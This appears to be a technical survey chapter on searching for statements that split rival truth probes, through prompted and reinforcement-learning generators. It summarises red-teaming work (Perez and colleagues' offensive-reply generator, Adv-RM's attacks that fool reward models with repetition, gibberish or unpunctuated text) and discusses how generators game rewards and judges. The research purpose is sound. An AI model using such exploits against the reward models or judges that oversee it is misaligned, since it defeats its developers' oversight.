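Once a formula chooses the statements, the main limit is what the generator proposes. *Re-Search* (2026) separated proposing from choosing in a 30-round questioning game. When four models each proposed a question and one of them chose, final scores were between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model chose. When the weak model GPT-OSS-120B wrote all four candidates, its score rose only from 4.16 to 4.57. For statements that split the probes, this suggests asking several models for one batch each before asking one model for several batches.

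### Blind and informed generators

The generator in the food example was blind, meaning it received scores but no explanation of what the probes might track. An informed generator also receives a hypothesis, such as "probe B tracks common belief", and could have written the statements about sugar and chewing gum in the first batch. This head start can be large if most statements on a topic don't split the probes, because a blind generator may then receive only near-zero scores for many rounds.

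Choudhury and colleagues compared two similar options. In one, the model received only the questions and answers so far. In the other, it also received a list of hypotheses and a request for questions that would divide the list into roughly equal parts. They found that the list helped the model propose informative questions, but that the questions might fit the listed hypotheses too closely. Giving the list worked well when the hypotheses were separate items, such as animals, and less well when they were complex and overlapping, such as descriptions of a person's taste in films. Hypotheses about probes look more like the film descriptions, because "what most people believe", "what confident writers assert" and "what sounds familiar" overlap a great deal.

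That overlap can make a wrong hypothesis look right. Suppose probe B responds to how familiar a statement sounds. An informed generator would write dozens of popular misconceptions. These usually sound familiar, so the probes would disagree on most of them, and the researcher would conclude that B tracks common belief. A better test is "The Moon is made of green cheese", a familiar statement that a probe for common belief should give a low probability and a probe for familiarity a high one. Instructions to write misconceptions don't call for this statement, because hardly anyone believes it.

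Language models seem prone to this kind of one-sided testing even without instructions. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 1960 psychology experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. Participants saw 2-4-6 and proposed further triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and tests only 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 will never find out that the rule is any three increasing numbers. All eleven model setups in the paper proposed more triples that fit their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Models that proposed contradicting triples more often also found the rule more often.

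Two prompts from research on people helped. One told the model to take a property of its previous triple and build a triple with the opposite property. The other asked it to find both the hidden rule and its complement. Average success rose from 42% to 56% among the six setups that reasoned before answering. The prompts helped less reliably among the five that answered immediately, where asking for two rules lowered average success from about 19% to 13%. A researcher using an informed generator could similarly ask it for statements that should *not* split the probes if the hypothesis is right, and check whether any do.

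One-sided testing is most harmful when the hypothesis is too narrow, as with familiarity. The generator's normal output will expose a hypothesis that is too broad. If B follows popular belief only about health, for example, misconceptions about history won't make the probes disagree, and the researcher will notice.

A hypothesis about B also directs the search away from A's errors. Misconceptions are false common beliefs, so if B does track common belief, A will be right on nearly every misconception where the two probes disagree. This result is a good reason to drop B, but it reveals little about where A fails. The researcher should also give the generator a hypothesis about how A might fail, much as Golan and colleagues rewrote sentences against each of their two models in turn.

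One compromise is to start with a blind generator, read the highest-scoring statements, form a hypothesis from them, and then test it with an informed generator. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, suggest a similar order for two tools from the AI company Anthropic. They suggest using Petri, which explores a model's behavior broadly, to discover a behavior, and then Bloom, which writes many test scenarios for a behavior the researcher names, to measure how common it is.

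Researchers tested Bloom on ten models with secret instructions to behave oddly, and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the odd behavior was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. But the researchers gave Bloom the right description of the behavior every time, so the result is good evidence for informed generators when the suspicion is correct, but doesn't show what happens when it is wrong.

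### A search for disagreement among twelve models

The largest published search of this type appears to be in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). Prompted models wrote several hundred thousand requests in one pass, without a feedback loop, and the researchers then filtered them for disagreement. They wanted to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. They reasoned that if a specification is unclear or contradicts itself, models trained on it will resolve the problem in different ways.

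The seeds were pairs of values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization", from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each of 150,000 random pairs, a model wrote a user request that forces a trade-off between the two. For the pair above, it wrote a request from a user who wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

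Many of the first requests were too neutral to push the answering models to extremes, so Zhang and colleagues had every request rewritten twice, once leaning heavily toward each value. This tripled the total. They split the generation about evenly among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, because each model tended toward its own style and topics. All three reasoned before writing, which produced harder requests that stayed closer to the chosen values. After removing refusals and incomplete outputs, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

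Twelve models then answered: five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. To compare the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value in each scenario, with seven possible responses ranging from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme support (6). A further prompt matched every real answer to a point on the scale. This worked better than asking a model for a number directly, which often gave inconsistent results. For a scenario x and a set of models M, the disagreement was

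D(x, M) = max(SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the models in M. A scenario counted as high-disagreement if D was at least 1.5, which guarantees that some pair of models is at least three points apart.

For two models, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so the threshold is a gap of three points, or half the scale. The equivalent for two truth probes would be a gap of 0.5. This cutoff is convenient because any larger gap puts the outputs on opposite sides of one half, so every statement that passes is a split statement. The threshold is hard to reach with twelve models. If eleven give the same score, the standard deviation reaches 1.5 only if the twelfth model's score is at the opposite end of the scale.

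The researchers also had to remove near-duplicates, for which they used a method called weighted k-center selection. A program first converts each scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. In the unweighted method, it starts with a random scenario and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen, stopping when even the farthest is too close. The weighted method also multiplies distances by disagreement scores, so when several scenarios are alike it favors the one that divides the models most. This left the following subsets:

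| Models compared | High-disagreement scenarios |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 43,960 |
| Five OpenAI models | 26,295 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 21,953 |
| Five Claude models | 20,790 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10,160 |
| Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet | 9,245 |

Of roughly 300,000 scenarios distinct enough to draw different behavior, more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models. Even closely related models disagreed on thousands of scenarios, which is encouraging for anyone comparing similar probes.

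Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement among models indicated faults in a specification. They took 1,000 scenarios from each of three pools and checked the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and an answer failed if a majority of them considered it a violation or could not tell. All five models failed in 1.1% of random scenarios, 3.6% of those with high disagreement among all twelve models, and 5.1% of those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models.

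All five models failed together more often when their answers were very different, which suggests that in some scenarios the specification leaves no acceptable answer. Otherwise, one might expect at least one of such varied answers to be acceptable. In one example, giving the information broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. High disagreement didn't always mean that a model was at fault, since all five OpenAI models passed in 17.9% of the scenarios that divided them.

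These percentages depend heavily on the judges, who agreed only moderately. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers, while the other judges each flagged about 36%. In the range with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

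The main difference from rival truth probes is that the disagreements here were between whole models, which came from four companies and differed in training data, size and intended behavior. Candidate probes read the activations of a single model and may differ only in their weights, so their split rate could easily be far lower. Scoring should take much less compute, because it requires one run of the probed model instead of twelve written answers and another model to place them on a scale.

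Joint failure also has no exact equivalent, because when two probes disagree on a statement that is clearly true or false, one of them must be right. The closest equivalent is a statement with no settled truth value, where neither answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that selecting for disagreement will raise the share of such statements, and that the judges meant to remove them will often disagree about which ones they are.

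Paired seeds are easy to use here too. For an informed generator, a researcher could pair a random topic with a relation between truth and belief, such as "true, but few people believe it". For a blind generator, the researcher could pair the topic with a type of claim, such as a cause, a date or a definition. Either pairing would push the generator away from the first few statements that come up for every topic.

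### Model-written evaluation sets

Researchers who build tests for language models use the same generate-then-filter technique and face a similar problem, because many questions don't separate the models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined a test of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, which its creators had designed to cover the subject rather than to separate models. If k of twelve models answer a question correctly, it separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs, which is 36 pairs when six models are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. All twelve models were right on 143 questions and all were wrong on five, so 36.5% of the questions separated no pair.

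In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) search for disagreement among models while generating the questions. For factual questions, a language model proposes subtopics, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages about them, and the model writes questions with answers from the passages. Each question must be of the right type, have an answer that follows from the passage, and pass a quality check by a language model. A panel of small models then answers the questions, and the panel's accuracy and agreement on each topic go into the prompt for the next batch.

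In the final selection, the program scores how well a question separates models as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer correctly. The score is highest, at 0.25, when half the models are correct. The program also removes near-duplicates and favors questions that differ from one another. For rival probes, p(1 − p) would have the same weakness as the original committee rule, because it ignores confidence.

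Writing from a source gives each statement a provisional label that does not depend on the probes or the probed model. These labels can be wrong. When Li and colleagues had people check their Wikipedia-based and computed answers, about 5% were wrong, rising to 7.2% in science. The generator is also limited to topics the source covers.

Deniz and colleagues also excluded the models that the finished test will measure from the panel that guides the writing, so the questions cannot be tailored to those models' quirks. This precaution is harder to copy with rival probes, because the probes that guide the search are also the ones being tested. A partial substitute would be to train each candidate probe several times on different samples of the same data, search with some of the copies, and keep only statements on which the remaining copies of rival probes also disagree.

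Filtering usually removes a modest share of model-written questions. In *BenchBench* (2026), Zheng, Luo and colleagues had language models write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and kept 14,893. Among the six models that wrote questions on every subject, the share discarded as ambiguous, wrongly answered or otherwise defective ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model. A search for split statements may lose far more, because it selects for odd cases.

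Models that wrote more defective questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, with a correlation of −0.62. But this correlation comes from only six models, and it weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. It also doesn't imply that a disagreement score will filter out bad statements, because a disagreement score lacks the check that Zheng and colleagues used. They measured whether the models that did well on the rest of a test also did well on a given question, and defective questions tend to fail that check.

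A question can pass every check and still not be useful. According to *SHELF* (2026), Gill and colleagues had a model write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The questions were valid by the original guidelines, but they were easier for models than the human-written ones. A prompted generator might likewise write clear, checkable statements on which truth probes agree more often than they do on human-written statements. A researcher can test for this by running a few hundred human-written statements on the same topics through the same probes and comparing how often the probes disagree on each set.

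## Generators trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights, so the generator becomes more likely to write the kinds of statements that have scored well.

### The training loop and its objective

One training step goes as follows:

1. The generator writes a batch of statements, choosing words partly at random so that the statements differ.
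2. A program computes each statement's disagreement score, as in the prompting loop. This score is the reward.
3. For each statement, the program subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of the other statements in the batch. The result is the statement's advantage.
4. A policy-gradient step adjusts the generator's weights slightly. Statements with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

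Suppose a batch contains the three statements scored earlier, about boiling water (0.003 bits), the banana (0.46) and the bridges of Ljubljana (0.03). The banana statement's advantage is 0.46 minus the average of the other two scores, or about 0.44. The advantages of the boiling water and bridges statements are −0.24 and −0.20. The step therefore makes the banana statement more probable. Because the same weights determine the probability of every statement, the step probably also makes similar statements more probable, such as "In botany, a cucumber is a fruit".

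The method needs only the scores, so it works with any kind of probe. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the common algorithms (PPO, RLOO and GRPO) as ways to maximize a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. Here the researcher wants statements whose labels will help choose a probe, and the disagreement score is the substitute.

The usual objective has two terms:

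J(π) = E[D(s)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the generator, π_ref is the reference model, and D(s) is the disagreement score of statement s. E[D(s)] is the average score of the statements that the generator writes, so the first term rewards the generator for statements on which the probes disagree. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log π(s) − log π_ref(s) over the same statements, and β sets its weight. The penalty grows as the generator writes more statements that the reference model would rarely write.

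Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, derive the best solution to this kind of objective as part of a larger result:

π*(s) ∝ π_ref(s) · exp(D(s)/β)

With β = 0.1, a statement that scores 0.46 becomes about 100 times more probable relative to one that scores zero. If one in 500 of the reference model's statements scores 0.46 and the rest score zero, the best generator's split rate is about 17%. Halving β to 0.05 raises the split rate to 95%. Real training only approximates this solution, and the trained generator tends to repeat a few successful patterns instead of producing all high-scoring statements more often.

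The KL penalty also helps keep the text readable. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses it to stop a trained question writer from producing meaningless adversarial strings, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists degenerate text and mode collapse among the results of maximizing reward alone. But the penalty only discourages nonsense and doesn't rule it out. With β = 0.1, training makes a garbled sentence that scores 1 bit about 220 times more likely relative to a clear one that scores 0.46 bits. The garbled sentence could be 200 times rarer in the reference model and still end up slightly more common.

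Training can also fail to start. If every statement in a batch gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from the disagreement term. When one statement in 500 splits the probes, a batch of 64 contains no statement that splits them about 88% of the time. A graded score helps because the generator can still learn from small differences between weak disagreements. A researcher can also first fine-tune the generator on split statements that a prompted generator has found.

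### Four ways to write test questions

The use of reinforcement learning to train one language model to expose another's faults goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They wanted questions that would make a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, give offensive replies. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier judged the replies. They compared four methods:

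- In zero-shot generation, the prompt was simply the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The model wrote 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7%, drew an offensive reply.
- In few-shot generation, the prompt also contained five of those questions, chosen at random with a strong preference for successful ones. The success rate rose and the questions stayed about as varied.
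- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained for one pass on the successful zero-shot questions. Its success rate was similar to that of few-shot generation, but the questions were less varied.
- In reinforcement learning, training started from the fine-tuned model and rewarded questions according to the classifier's score for the reply. With the weakest KL penalty tested, the success rate exceeded 40%.

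That last generator relied on one effective pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Perez and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight between 0 and 1 and the reward the remainder. With a KL weight of 0.3, the generator produced the "invisible" questions. At 0.4, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those that paid human testers had written for an existing dataset.

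The same classifier provided the reward and counted the successes, so the 40% may include replies that it wrongly labeled offensive. A split rate measured with the same probes used to train the generator has the same weakness.

### Adv-RM

The system most similar to a trained generator of split statements is Adv-RM, which was built to make two reward models disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. A reward model scores a chatbot's response to a prompt, estimating how much people would like it. Developers train chatbots on these scores, which favors any bad response that the reward model scores highly. Adv-RM trains a language model to write such responses, so that developers can correct the reward model before using it to train a chatbot.

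Let R₁ be the reward model under attack and R₂ a second one, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the average R₁ score of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant C has a size of 25 in the experiments, which is large enough that a response below the threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

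Three made-up responses show why the formula needs both λ and the threshold. Assume that T(x) is zero:

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | Reward with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with different degrees of praise | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Bad, but R₁ rates it above average | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Bad, and both rate it poorly | −2.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 28.0 | −27.0 |

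The plain difference gives the highest reward to the good response, even though that response exposes no fault in R₁. A large λ fixes this, but then the response that both models rate poorly gets the highest reward. With the threshold added, the highest reward goes to the response that R₁ wrongly rates above average.

After training, a filter keeps responses that exceed the threshold and have disagreement more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the starting model's responses. If disagreement on the starting model's responses followed a bell curve, about one in 40 of them would be that extreme.

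Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM in an artificial setting, where scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, called gold scores, stood in for human preferences. R₁ and R₂ were smaller models that differed only in the random order of their training data. Under the strict definition, an attack succeeded if the response's R₁ score was above average and its gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On held-out prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time. Ordinary training against R₁ alone, continued far past its best point, succeeded 1.3% of the time. Two older attacks, which swap in synonyms or change the style of a text, never succeeded.

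They also removed parts of the system one at a time. The strict success rate on training prompts was 92.9% for the full system, 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold. These results fit the made-up example, where a generator without the threshold can earn a high reward from text that neither reward model scores highly.

Next, they attacked three leading reward models of the time. Here an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above another response that the judge preferred. People judged 50 pairs for each method:

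| Target | Second reward model | Adv-RM, judged by people | Best baseline, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Llama-Nemotron 70B | 100% | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | An in-house model | 83% | 24% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Llama-Nemotron 70B | 79% | 18% | 76% | 82% |

Each target had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks on Skywork worked only weakly on the other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

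Finally, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the successful attacks to the reward model's training data, retrained it from scratch and ran the search again. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Chatbot training with the retrained reward models stayed stable for two to three times as many steps as with the original ones.

When a search fails, the reward model may still have faults that the generator cannot find. Bukharin and colleagues note that the method will miss bad responses that both models rate highly. Likewise, if a trained generator finds no statements on which two truth probes disagree, the probes may be nearly equivalent, they may share the same error, or the generator may have missed such statements.

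### When disagreement indicates an error

Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between a response's gold score and how much R₁ and R₂ disagreed on it. The correlation was almost zero (−0.05) for ordinary responses from the starting model, but −0.70 for responses from the trained generator, so the trained generator's responses were usually worse when R₁ and R₂ disagreed more.

One likely reason is that two similar reward models differ only slightly on ordinary responses, and those differences are mostly noise. The search finds large differences, which usually arise because R₁ has overrated a bad response. The search also makes the correlation easier to find because it keeps R₁'s scores high. Most of the remaining variation in disagreement then comes from R₂, so the correlation mainly measures how well R₂ recognizes bad responses.

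For truth probes, this suggests ignoring small gaps on ordinary statements and searching for large ones. The figure of −0.70 does not apply to truth probes, because a gap between two probes doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. A gap between two reward models can indicate a bad response because the search looks for bad responses.

Formenti and colleagues found a clearer signal on ordinary text, where disagreement picked out hard cases even without a search. They trained five preference models, which estimate the probability that people would prefer one response to another, and treated a language model's answers as correct. The models' average prediction was right on 92.0% of the comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% of those with the most. The two results don't contradict each other, because Formenti and colleagues measured errors in predicted preferences, whereas Bukharin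 and colleagues measured the quality of single responses.

### One-sided and symmetric rewards

Adv-RM rewards only responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores low, on the assumption that R₁ is wrong. Bukharin and colleagues add these responses to the training data as bad examples without having a person check each one. This is reasonable for reward models because most strange responses are bad, but a strange statement can be true, as in the banana example.

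Copying the reward for truth probes gives

p_B − λp_A if p_B > 0.5

and a large negative number otherwise. This rewards statements that probe B classifies as true and probe A as false. A researcher who already knew that B was the faulty probe could use it to collect examples of B's errors, but a researcher who is choosing between the probes doesn't know that.

Adv-RM's results show that attacking only one of two reward models can bias a comparison between them. In the artificial setting, R₁ and R₂ differed only in the order of their training data, so there was no reason to expect one to be much better. The search still found errors in R₁ for nearly every prompt. Anyone who used those responses to choose between the two would have picked R₂, and would probably have picked R₁ if the roles had been reversed. Llama-Nemotron was the second reward model in the attacks on Skywork and Nemotron 340B,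 but when it was the target, people judged 83% of the attacks successful.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) also found this bias in research on test sets, reported in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They removed questions that were easy for one chosen model, ranked 18 models on the rest, and repeated this with each model as the chosen one. A model usually fell several places when the questions had been selected against it, and it never rose. The selection also favored questions whose labels people disagreed about.

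The following made-up counts show how a one-sided search can reverse the choice between truth probes. Suppose 100 clear statements split the probes:

| Probe outputs | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| A says true, B says false | 45 | 15 |
| A says false, B says true | 25 | 15 |

Probe A is right on 60 of the 100 statements, 45 of them true and 15 false. But with the one-sided reward, the generator learns to write only statements in the bottom row, where B is right on 25 of 40. The researcher would then keep B, the worse probe, even if every trusted label were correct. This could happen if A rejected many true sentences because they contained a negation, a tendency that Mishra and colleagues found in their medical probes.

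A large λ also distorts what the generator learns. With λ = 10, outputs of 0.60 from B and 0.01 from A receive a reward of 0.50, while outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 receive only 0.45. The generator learns to push A's output toward zero even when B's output is close to 0.5. Reward models need λ because their scores have no fixed boundary between good and bad. Truth probes have a boundary at 0.5, so it is enough to require that their outputs fall on opposite sides of it.

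The simplest disagreement score, |p_A − p_B|, is a symmetric reward because it is the same whichever probe has the higher output. With more than two probes, the researcher can use the variance of their outputs or the expected information from a label.

Even with a symmetric reward, the generator may write mostly statements that the same probe rates higher, if those are easier to produce. A safer design is to train two generators from the same reference model, one with the reward p_A − p_B and the other with p_B − p_A. Golan and colleagues similarly ran each search for controversial sentences twice, with the two models' roles reversed. The researcher can then label equal numbers of statements from each generator and report the results separately. In the example above, A would be right on 75% of the statements in the top row and 38% of those in the bottom row. A researcher who reported only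 a combined percentage would miss that A has a weakness of its own.

Formenti and colleagues used a symmetric reward, the variance of the five preference models' predictions. One language model learned to write responses that would keep the preference models in agreement, and another learned to write alternatives that would make them disagree. Both had KL penalties. They set a cutoff that 10.0% of comparisons from the untrained pair exceeded. After training, 33.7% exceeded it. Comparisons that both exceeded the cutoff and had a wrong average prediction rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of the total.

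The trained pair produced over three times as many high-disagreement comparisons, but about twice as many errors among them. The error rate among comparisons above the cutoff was about 30% after training and, judging from these percentages, about 44% before. Across all comparisons, it was 19.4% for the trained pair and 34.3% for the untrained pair. The lower error rate matters less for two truth probes, because one of them must be wrong on every clear split statement. Still, a rise in disagreement may not bring an equal rise in errors. The disagreements also remained small on average, with a typical standard deviation of at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of them would probably not have been split statements.

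### How a generator can game the reward

Reward gaming means earning a high reward without producing what the researcher wants. For this generator, it means writing statements that make the probes disagree but whose labels would be meaningless, impossible to obtain or irrelevant. For example, the probes can disagree on a garbled statement even though it doesn't separate truth from common belief.

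Vague claims are probably the easiest way to do this, since the generator can write them fluently and incur little KL penalty. "Fresh vegetables are better than frozen ones" already scored 0.25 bits in the prompting example. Made-up names may work too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* includes statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and reports that ordinary two-way probes often confidently classify such statements as true or false. If two probes confidently classify them differently, the generator can produce endless split statements by inventing names.

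A generator might also produce garbled text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, changed their word order and translated them, then trained and tested probes on the results. They used ten models from four families. On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the text's perplexity rose, meaning that the model gave the actual words lower probabilities. The researchers had retrained the probes on the altered text, so the fall shows that the activations separated true from false statements less well, not that the text was unfamiliar to the probes. Two probes may disagree largely by chance when the signal is this weak, and a generator can earn reward by finding the cases in which they do.

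*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) distinguishes contradictions, which combine claims that cannot all be true, from paradoxes such as "This sentence is false". If falsehood and impossibility have different directions in the activations, two probes that weight those directions differently could disagree on a contradiction such as "This triangle has four sides". A researcher can label the contradiction false, but checking the probes against that label may show only how each one handles impossible claims. Paradoxes need different treatment because they have no agreed truth value to use as a label.

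A generator could also exploit its reward by writing longer statements. In *G-Zero* (2026), one model writes tasks for another, and a length penalty discourages the writer from using excessively long text to shift the other model's responses. A statement generator could similarly join ten claims with "and", so that one obscure false claim makes the whole statement false. If the probes disagree, the label won't show which claim caused the disagreement.

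*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) explains that a model with enough freedom in setting problems can get the best possible reward regardless of what the solver does. For example, a question writer that gets the most reward when solvers succeed half the time could ask them to guess a coin toss, and better solvers would not change the result. Similarly, better probes won't stop a generator from finding statements that have no right answer.

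In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) trained a model to write mathematics questions on which three solvers give different answers. Over eight batches, the average disagreement reward rose from 0.609 to 0.718, where 0 means all three solvers agree and 1 means all three differ. Models trained on the resulting questions improved by an average of 1.34 percentage points on three sets of competition problems, so at least some of the questions were useful. But an ill-posed question can also draw three different answers, so the rise in reward alone does not show what kind of questions the model learned to write. The paper cites an earlier system, R-Zero, which rewards questions that leave a single solver uncertain. The accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

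### Adding a validity term

A validity term makes the reward depend on a judge's verdict as well as on the probes:

r(s) = D(s) if the judge accepts s, and −c if the judge rejects it

The KL penalty still applies. The judge checks that the statement is clear, has a truth value and can be verified. It should not assess whether the statement is true, because its mistakes about truth would then affect which statements are kept.

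Simple penalties for malformed output are common. Perez and colleagues gave a reward of −3 to any output without a question mark, and Selvendran and Zhang gave −1 to questions in the wrong format. These rules catch only malformed text. *WIST* (2026) penalizes questions whose answers cannot be verified. Both *WIST* and *SPICE* (2025) generate questions from web documents, and *SPICE* requires each answer to come from a document. Working from a document gives the generator less freedom to invent places or leave terms undefined.

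A larger penalty for rejected statements reduces the share of garbled statements the judge must catch. Suppose a type of garbled statement scores 0.90 and a clear split statement scores 0.46. If rejected statements score zero, the judge must catch more than 49% of the garbled ones before clear statements score higher on average. If they score −1, catching 24% is enough.

Under a harsh penalty, the average reward for clear split statements falls below zero if the judge wrongly rejects more than about 32% of them. The generator will then learn to write ordinary facts such as "Paris is in France", which score almost nothing but are rarely rejected. The judge is especially likely to reject split statements wrongly, because surprising truths can look like mistakes.

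These calculations also assume that the judge catches the same share of every kind of garbled statement. A trained generator will instead find the kinds that the judge misses, and so exploit the judge as well as the probes. Adv-RM's results suggest that this risk is real. People judged 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron successful, but Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. The figures are not directly comparable, because the model judge had to prefer the same response in both orders. However, Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool model judges.

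One precaution is to keep a second judge out of the reward and use it only to check samples during training. If the first judge's acceptance rate stays high while the second judge's falls, the generator has probably learned to exploit the first. People should also regularly read some of the highest-scoring statements, because two language models may make the same mistakes.

The judge needn't read every statement. In *MathDuels* (2026), where models write mathematics problems for one another, a verifier checks a problem only when at least one solver's answer differs from that of the model that wrote it, and drops the problem if it lacks a single well-defined answer. A researcher could likewise run the truth probes first and send only statements with high disagreement scores to the judge. Other statements would receive almost no reward even if they were valid, so leaving them unchecked gives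 the generator little opportunity to game the reward.

A validity term cannot replace the KL penalty or a varied set of topics, because a judge that sees one statement at a time cannot detect that thousands of valid statements all use the same trick. Formenti and colleagues also trained the disagreement-seeking model against a fixed partner, and it followed instructions less well than the version whose partner kept learning. This fits their suspicion that a fixed opponent encourages narrow tricks. Candidate probes stay fixed throughout training, so training could push a generator of split statements toward such tricks too.

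## Why trained generators repeat themselves, and what restores variety

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a generator's output to a few repeated patterns, such as the questions about being invisible that Perez and colleagues' generator learned to write. It makes choosing between truth probes harder, because a thousand statements built on one trick provide little more information than ten. Much of the narrowing follows from the training objective and would occur even if training worked perfectly, although it is commonly explained by too little exploration during training.

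### The best solution is already narrow

Written as sums over all possible statements, the objective with a KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(s) D(s) − β Σ π(s) log [π(s) / π_ref(s)]

The probabilities π(s) must add up to one. To find the best generator under that condition, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds the term λ[Σ π(s) − 1] to the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each π(s) to zero:

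D(s) − β (log [π(s) / π_ref(s)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(s) gives

log π(s) = log π_ref(s) + D(s)/β + c

where c is the same for every statement. Taking exponentials, and dividing by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the formula from the previous section:

π*(s) = π_ref(s) · exp(D(s)/β) / Z

For any two statements a and b, Z cancels out of the ratio:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp([D(a) − D(b)] / β)

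GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this ratio to explain two ways of losing variety.

A trained generator can repeat itself when different kinds of statements earn equal rewards. Suppose the reference model writes food misconceptions 100 times as often as statements with surprising numbers, and both kinds score 0.46 bits. The exponential of the reward difference is then 1, so the trained generator also writes the misconceptions 100 times as often. Lowering β makes both kinds more common relative to ordinary facts but doesn't change the ratio between them.

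The other occurs when the rewards differ slightly. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.1 bits multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. If the misconceptions score higher, the odds favor them by about 14,800 to 1, but if the statements with numbers score higher, the odds favor those by only about 1.5 to 1. Poorly calibrated probes could easily produce a 0.1-bit gap unrelated to how useful the statements are.

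*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument about reward maximization in general, and calls insufficient exploration an incomplete explanation. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best solution gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but some of those probabilities can be too small to produce variety in practice. At odds of 14,800 to 1 against the rarer kind of statement, a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in 15 of containing even one.

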